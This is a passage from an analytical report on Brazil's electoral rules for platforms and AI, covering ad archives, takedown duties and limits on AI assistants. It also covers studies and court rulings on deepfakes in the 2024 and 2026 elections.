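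The difficulty is clearest with paid content. The Supreme Court treated it more strictly than ordinary posts because the platform approves and profits from it. But Article 28 of the propaganda resolution still generally requires a court order before a platform is liable for boosted content. In 2026 the TSE added exceptions for false claims about the voting system, incitement to crimes against democracy, attempts to subvert the constitutional order and political violence against women, but not for unlabelled AI content. If the hospital video were a paid ad, Article 28 would seem to protect the platform until a judge intervened, while Article 9-E would require immediate removal. Boselli and colleagues asked the TSE to say which rule prevails.

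### The ad archive and Google's withdrawal

Article 27-A requires platforms that sell paid boosting of political content to keep a public archive of those ads, updated in real time. The archive must show each ad's content, cost, sponsor, reach and target audience. Users must be able to search it by keyword or advertiser, and researchers must be able to collect the data automatically. The duty applies all year, including in years without elections, and a platform must comply before the TSE will accredit it to sell electoral ads.

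The resolution defines political content broadly, covering elections, parties, candidates, officeholders, government proposals, bills and the exercise of political rights, regardless of how the platform classifies the ad. If an environmental group paid in 2025 to promote a post about a forestry bill, the post would belong in the archive.

Google stopped accepting political ads in Brazil on 1 May 2024. Google's *Policy update* (2024) said the change was to align its policy with the 2024 resolution, while its press statement, as reported by Itabira Online, mentioned only the new electoral rules coming into force. *Google Reduces Transparency of Political Ads in Brazil and Disobeys TSE Resolution* (2024), by NetLab UFRJ, a research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, attributes the ban to the archive duty. The evidence supports this explanation, because the list of prohibited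 subjects in Google's *Update to Political Content policy (April 2024)* (2024) closely follows the definition in Article 27-A, and the ban began just as the 60 days that platforms had to build an archive ran out. As that deadline expired, X also removed Brazil from the countries where it accepted political ads, according to Itabira Online, although it had not been accepting campaign ads there before.

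A company that bans political ads still has to identify them in order to refuse them, and NetLab UFRJ found that Google identified them poorly. An ad that gets past the ban is worse for transparency than one sold openly, because the company has no reason to file it as political. A columnist in Congresso em Foco argued that the ban would hurt newcomers most, such as first-time candidates for city council. That is plausible, since established politicians already have an audience, but it is only a prediction.

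Companies also cooperated voluntarily with the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE). In the court's *Memorando de Entendimento*, Google agreed to train parties and fact-checkers and to use its best efforts to create an election information page. Meta displayed official election information and connected its reporting channels to the TSE's disinformation alert system. Kira and colleagues consider these steps consistent with Article 9-D, but note that false information and deepfakes still circulated widely.

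### Copies and compliance plans in 2026

The 2026 resolution extended Article 9-E. In 2024, the article's entry on AI mentioned only the label rules, so it did not cover a properly labeled deepfake, even though Article 9-C prohibited it. The entry now covers synthetic content that breaks any of the resolution's bans. The court also added political violence against women to the article's list and told platforms to give candidates and parties a dedicated way to report breaches.

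Another new entry requires platforms to remove identical or "substantially equivalent" copies of content once they know an electoral court has ordered it taken down, without waiting for a new order. The judge can also alert other platforms. This saves candidates from suing over every repost, but platforms have to decide what counts as equivalent. The text has no exception for journalism, so a platform could remove a news report that shows ten seconds of a banned video. Mendonça refused to order automatic blocking in the football case because of this danger, but a platform worried about liability may be less careful.

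Boselli and colleagues point out that the wording could awkwardly imply that the other entries need a new order, since the court specified that copies do not. They also find the safeguards for users too narrow. Under the 2026 text, a platform must explain a removal and allow an appeal in the four exceptional categories of boosted content, and the person who posted it may ask a court to restore it. The campaign behind the unpaid hospital video is not guaranteed an explanation or an internal appeal.

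Article 125-B requires platforms to write compliance plans with measures for each duty, measurable indicators and deadlines. Boselli and colleagues call this an undeniable advance, but object that the article does not clearly require platforms to publish the plans. They also read it as binding only companies that sell electoral ads, which would let a company avoid it by declaring a ban on those ads, as Google did in 2024, even if some still got through. This reading may be too narrow, because the article's opening words refer to internet platforms in general. But even if the article covers all platforms, the only consequence it specifies is loss of access to the electoral ad market, which would not deter a company that has already left that market.

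### Limits on general AI assistants

The 2026 resolution also regulates AI systems, other than campaign chatbots, that voters consult on their own. Article 28, paragraph 1-C, bars providers from letting these systems rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates or parties, even if the user asks. The systems may not give opinions, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone, directly or indirectly. They also may not create sexual images of candidates, or campaign ads that amount to political violence against women. Nunes Marques said the limit on recommendations was meant to keep algorithms from interfering in voters' decisions.

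An assistant can presumably still summarise a candidate's health plan, but it is not allowed to answer "Who has the best health plan?" Many ordinary questions are harder to classify. If a voter asks which candidates for governor want to privatise the water company, an accurate list helps her choose, but it also selects some candidates over others. A truthful answer about a candidate's criminal conviction disfavours that candidate. A literal reading of the ban on indirect disfavour could make assistants refuse to give voters useful facts.

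Boselli and colleagues welcome the rule, which several civil-society groups had proposed. They cite a survey in which 9.7 per cent of Brazilians used AI chatbots for information, rising to 13.3 per cent among people aged 25 to 34, and warn that chatbots invent facts about candidates. But the rule does not directly address that problem. It prohibits even a well-reasoned recommendation, yet a chatbot that gets a candidate's party wrong without favouring anyone does not obviously break it. The ban on sexual images fits its purpose better, because removing such an image later does not undo the harm.

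João Victor Archegas, a lawyer at the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, told Courthouse News that companies might have to make structural changes to their systems to comply, since it would be hard to make a separate version of a model for an election. He thought many of the rules were important, but said they made the TSE act as a platform regulator and would be very hard to enforce against foreign companies. Neisser pointed out that the court had worked with social networks under formal agreements since 2018 but had no agreement with OpenAI. Neisser did not expect one in time for the 2026 vote.

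## What studies of the 2024 campaign found

Nobody knows how many deepfakes circulated in the 2024 municipal elections, but four studies give a partial picture. DFRLab searched for people talking about deepfakes and published *Brazil’s electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections* a month after the runoff. Ana Claudia Santano looked for the videos themselves in *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras*, written for the election-observation group Transparência Eleitoral Brasil. Leite and Azeredo examined court decisions, as did Caballero, Ammon and colleagues (2024) in *Construindo Consensos*, a report from the Brasília law and policy school IDP.

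| Study | Material searched | Period in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFRLab | News sites, social networks, 290 public WhatsApp groups and 815 profiles of mayoral candidates in state capitals | 1 May to 27 October | 78 confirmed or alleged deepfakes in 67 cities |
| Santano | TikTok, including 975 accounts of candidates, influencers and media outlets | 4 September to 28 October | 20 videos suspected of using AI |
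| Caballero and colleagues | Regional court decisions containing the word "deepfake" | March to 19 September | 56 decisions |
| Leite and Azeredo | Regional appellate decisions containing "artificial intelligence" | 1 March to 31 December | 310 decisions |

### Accusations on WhatsApp and jokes on TikTok

DFRLab searched for "deepfake" and "artificial intelligence" in Portuguese because no tool can reliably collect synthetic content across platforms, and people who make deceptive fakes do not disclose them. Of the 78 cases, 48 were videos, 17 were audio clips and six were images. The researchers could not determine the format of the other seven. WhatsApp had the most cases, with 25, followed by Instagram with 13.

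In the largest group, 27 cases, candidates were accused of crimes or misconduct, often through a supposed leak. In Ribeirão Pires, in São Paulo state, a candidate for mayor reported a clip in which he could apparently be heard admitting to tampering with an opinion poll. Ten cases involved imitations of journalists or news programmes, and eight involved misleading information about matters such as rally dates or how to vote. Only eight cases were satire.

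These figures don't show how common deepfakes were, because a case was counted only if somebody suspected a fake and said so using DFRLab's search terms. The count would miss a cloned voice that fooled everyone in a WhatsApp group but include false alarms, such as the crude clown montage from Gravataí. In a town in Pará, the mayor reported an incriminating video as a deepfake after its caption identified him as the man in it, but the video could have been real footage of someone else with a false caption.

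The 78 cases also can't be compared with a total, because nobody counted all the campaign posts or all the AI-made ones. The other 5,501 municipalities may also have had deepfakes. Most have far less press coverage than São Paulo, which had eight cases, and the candidate profiles that DFRLab followed were all from state capitals. The share of cases that reached the authorities, 49 of 78, doesn't show how often victims complain, because a complaint is often what makes a case public.

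Santano expected that campaigns had not used AI widely for disinformation and that most uses were humorous or satirical. She limited the study to TikTok after Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool researchers had used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Her team searched for terms such as "AI" and "deepfakes" together with "elections", monitored the 975 accounts and ran suspicious videos through TrueMedia, a free detection tool. The team also drew on an observatory run by Data Privacy Brasil and two partners, which Rodrigues (2025) describes as an online register of possible breaches of the TSE's rules.

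The final sample of 20 videos was mostly humour and satire, and Santano judged that none had a broad impact. She classified them as "electorally indifferent", the courts' term for material that electoral law does not cover because it has no real connection to the election.

The method made this result likely, because people who label a TikTok video "AI" are usually not trying to deceive anyone. Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from where the researchers looked. TikTok accounted for only three of DFRLab's cases, and a candidate has more reason to complain about a cloned voice confessing to a crime in his name than a viewer has to complain about a joke.

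*Once a trailblazer in electoral AI rules, Brazil is now falling behind* (The Brazilian Report, 2026) summarises a study by the Getulio Vargas Foundation's communication school, which found that most AI-made content that gained traction was satirical and easy to identify. This supports Santano on the content that spread widely. But an audio clip may affect a mayoral race by reaching only a few local WhatsApp groups, which are the hardest place for researchers to look.

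### How the regional courts ruled

Caballero and colleagues searched the TSE's case-law database and Jusbrasil, a legal search service, after finding the court's own repository of decisions empty. They found 57 decisions by regional courts, one of them sealed. In some of the other 56, the deepfake was only an allegation. In one Pernambuco case, a party complained of a deepfake but the court ruled only on hashtags such as "#liar".

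In 14 decisions, the judges held that the content was not electoral, which put it outside their jurisdiction. They found it electoral in 34, and in the rest the question did not arise. Timing explains much of this, as at least 51 of the cases concerned material from before the campaign opened on 16 August. Before the campaign, a post normally counts as unlawful early propaganda only if it asks people to vote for or against someone, seriously attacks a candidate's honour or spreads a known falsehood. Some judges applied that test first and considered the deepfake ban only if the post failed it, an approach close to the one the TSE took in September 2026.

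São Paulo's regional court did this with a video by mayoral candidate Tabata Amaral that put her rival Ricardo Nunes's face on Ken's body in a scene from the film *Barbie*. The court found no request for votes, saw the video as political criticism, and said no voter could mistake the scene for real.

The regional court in Minas Gerais took the opposite approach to a much gentler video. A candidate for deputy mayor of Uberlândia posted a video, labelled as AI-made, in which his dead grandfather, a four-time mayor of the city, hugged him. The court ordered its immediate removal under threat of a fine. It held that the ban was total and applied before and during the campaign, whether or not the video misled anyone.

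The courts also disagreed about how realistic a deepfake had to be. Judges in Mato Grosso do Sul decided that a computer-generated voice mocking a town's potholes did not qualify because a deepfake must appear authentic. The Minas Gerais court did not require this. Caballero and colleagues asked the TSE for a definitive interpretation, but its full court did not rule on the point until May 2026.

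Disagreement about WhatsApp had more practical importance, since so many of the alleged fakes circulated there. Courts generally treat messages in private or restricted groups as outside the propaganda rules unless the content spreads further. In all 21 decisions that Caballero and colleagues counted on messaging apps, the potential to go viral was a crucial factor. But the courts had no common threshold:

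- In Goiás, a group of 108 people was too small to matter in a city with more than 150,000 voters.
- In Pernambuco, groups with 308 members in total were enough.
- In Sergipe, the court accepted that a video falsely showed a candidate praising an opponent, but found no evidence of wide circulation and no breach.
- In Maranhão, a group of more than 700 members counted as public because anyone interested in local affairs could join.

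Caballero and colleagues report the first two decisions, and Leite and Azeredo report the other two. Protecting private conversation is reasonable, but a victim can usually see only the groups that she or her supporters belong to, so she may be unable to prove that a clip went viral.

Many of the 310 decisions in Leite and Azeredo's article mention AI without applying the 2024 resolution. They discuss only a few in detail, so the article is better evidence of how judges reasoned than of how often they reached each result. Two rulings from Maranhão show what kind of satire one court would allow. In Icatu, a video used the cloned voice of news presenter William Bonner to announce that councillors missing for three years had been found. The court allowed it because it considered the video biting humour without sophisticated manipulation.

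In Santa Luzia, another video made local politicians appear to confess to belonging to a rival's *quadrilha*, which means both a folk dance and a criminal gang. The court ruled the video unlawful. It acknowledged that lawyers might find the editing crude, but noted that the audience was a town of about 45,000 voters of all education levels.

The different results are defensible, because the Icatu video was an exaggerated complaint about absent councillors, while the other made people appear to admit to specific crimes. The reasoning about crude editing is less consistent, since it helped the maker of the first video but not the maker of the second. A campaign could hardly have predicted whether crude editing would help.

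### Sexual deepfakes of candidates

DFRLab found five cases of sexual deepfakes, all of women, in Rio de Janeiro, São Paulo, Bauru and Taubaté. In one, an account on X posted two fake images of Tabata Amaral, one showing her in a swimsuit and the other in Playboy bunny ears. The post had 2,200 likes when the researchers recorded it. The TSE's deepfake ban did not cover the images because they were stills.

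Caballero and colleagues found no regional ruling on sexual deepfakes up to 19 September, although the press had reported cases and three of the women targeted had gone to the criminal authorities by the end of that month. One possible explanation is slow investigations. Another is that a complaint about irregular propaganda must include proof of who was responsible or, failing that, that the candidate who benefited knew about it. Such proof is nearly impossible to get when an anonymous image passes from group to group. In Paraná, a court rejected a complaint about a non-sexual deepfake because screenshots of a WhatsApp group did not prove who had posted it.

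A victim may also decide that a lawsuit would draw more attention to the image. For these reasons, the lack of rulings is poor evidence of how common the abuse was. Caballero and colleagues suggest that electoral judges use Article 21 of the Marco Civil, which makes a platform liable if it fails to remove non-consensual nude images after the victim notifies it. The victim would then not have to identify the image's author. But the article refers to private sexual scenes, so a judge would have to accept that it covers fabricated ones.

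Several videos in Santano's sample contained no nudity but joked about a romance between Amaral and Pablo Marçal, another candidate for mayor. Santano considered them satire with no bearing on the election, but warned that they might still count as the crime of political violence against women. In a University of Brasília dissertation on 101 regional rulings from 2024, Ingrid Borges de Azevedo also concludes that deepfakes can be a form of gender-based political violence.

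### The Fortaleza recording and the burden of proof

During the runoff in Fortaleza, an audio clip circulated on WhatsApp in which a voice like André Fernandes's discussed giving money to pastors and community leaders to buy votes. Fernandes called it a deepfake and blamed his opponent, Evandro Leitão. He had also challenged a Leitão video that showed fake celebrity endorsements. When DFRLab published its study, Fernandes had offered no evidence that the audio was false. Projeto Comprova, a fact-checking organisation, had submitted the audio to experts and detection tools, but the results were inconclusive.

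DFRLab presents this as an example of the "liar's dividend", the benefit of being able to dismiss genuine recordings as fakes because people know that convincing fakes exist. The evidence does not establish this, because nobody has shown that the recording was genuine. Voters had to choose a mayor without knowing whether Fernandes was the victim of a serious deepfake or the recording was real evidence of a plan to buy votes. If it was real, the possibility that it was fake still gave them reason to ignore it. The deepfake ban would not apply to a candidate who lied about a real recording, because he would not have fabricated anything.

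Courts had the same difficulty with proof. In Ipojuca, Pernambuco, two people faced a fine of R$20,000 for sharing videos that accused a councillor and the mayor of loan-sharking and corruption. They objected that no expert had examined the videos. The regional court held that the edits were too obvious to need an expert, and that it did not matter who had made the videos because the two had shared them. In Minas Gerais, the regional court annulled a judgment that had barred a candidate for councillor from office for eight years and fined her R$50,000, partly over an allegedly manipulated video. The appeal judge saw signs of cuts but could not be sure that anyone had used AI, so she required an expert examination.

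The difference in penalties partly reconciles these rulings, which Leite and Azeredo present as conflicting. A court should want stronger evidence before ending someone's political career than before imposing a fine. The Pernambuco approach has become harder to use since the TSE decided in September 2026 that a deepfake must be realistic. A video that a judge can immediately see is fake may no longer count as a deepfake under the rules, and the ban now applies mainly to the fakes that are hardest to prove.

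One of the two responses in the 2026 resolution, Article 9-I, allows the burden of proof to shift to the person who posted the content. This makes sense for a campaign that posts its own video, because the campaign has the original files and knows how it made them.

Shifting the burden of proof works badly for leaks. If a supporter of Leitão had shared the Fortaleza audio and Fernandes had sued under the 2026 rules, the supporter would probably not have known who recorded it, and could not have proved it genuine even if it was. The rule would then help a candidate suppress a genuine recording by calling it fake. A judge could avoid this by requiring some initial evidence of AI, since the article refers to complaints about AI-made content. But that evidence is often hard to get, which is the problem the article is meant to solve.

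Article 9-J lets electoral courts sign agreements with universities and other bodies that employ experts in digital forensics and AI. Candidates and parties do not have to hire those experts. The agreements could make examinations like the one in Minas Gerais cheaper and faster, but the experts who examined the Fortaleza audio could not settle the question either. Time is also short, since the 2024 runoff took place three weeks after the first round.

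### Deterrence or little use

Most accounts agree that AI disrupted the 2024 elections less than many had feared. Santano writes that the predominance of satire confirms the resolution's initial effectiveness, the reasoning being that candidates avoided deepfakes because they could lose their registration or office. But her study includes no comparison that could show this, and she acknowledges that AI's limited impact may be due to the local scale of municipal elections. Campaigns may also have had little use for AI in 2024, when convincing fakes took more effort and old methods of spreading falsehoods still worked.

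To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how much campaigns would have used AI without the rules. The rules applied to every municipality at once, so researchers cannot compare towns with and without them. The previous municipal elections, in 2020, are a poor baseline because generative tools were far less capable then. Searches of TikTok or court records also miss any deepfake that a campaign adviser considered and then rejected.

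Caballero and colleagues found only two decisions about material from after the campaign opened. That low count can give a false impression of deterrence, because cases take weeks to reach a regional court and the search ended on 19 September.

Some evidence suggests that the threat of losing office was not a strong deterrent. It should have had the most effect on candidates posting under their own names, yet DFRLab found that a candidate for mayor in Maranhão posted an Instagram video in which a fake William Bonner promoted his campaign. It also found that Bruno Reis, a candidate for mayor of Salvador, posted two AI-made videos of himself dancing to his jingles. They may not have known the rules or may have thought such videos harmless. However, the most damaging fakes often circulated on WhatsApp, where authors are difficult to trace. The rules may have led people to hide their identities,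 but WhatsApp was already a major channel for political falsehoods in 2018.

Later figures fit the idea that AI use was low in 2024 mainly because the technology was still spreading. According to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026), the fact-checking agency Lupa found that the spread of AI-made fake content rose 308 per cent from 2024 to 2025, while the 2024 resolution remained in force. But Brazil had no general or municipal elections in 2025, so the threat of losing a candidacy applied to few people.

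The general elections of October 2026 are a better test because the rules were somewhat stricter by then. Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026) reported that Lupa's monitoring project, VigIA, had classified 554 of 920 AI-made items as deepfakes by early October. By the eve of the runoff, VigIA had counted 1,423 AI-made posts since 16 August, 54 per cent of them without a label, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026). Verificado's *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026) reported that AI was most often used to fake endorsements of candidates, in videos with millions of views.

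A survey by IDP and Jusbrasil found 403 electoral-court decisions on deepfakes since 2020, with a 356 per cent increase in 2026, according to Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026*. The increase could be due to more deepfakes, more willingness to sue, or both.

Lupa's total is not comparable with DFRLab's 78 cases, because Lupa tracked AI-made posts directly and its deepfakes need not meet the TSE's narrower definition. But the 2026 figures suggest that the threat of severe penalties was not enough to keep deepfakes out of campaigns. More than half of the posts Lupa found did not comply with the label rule, even though it is the easiest of the AI rules to follow.
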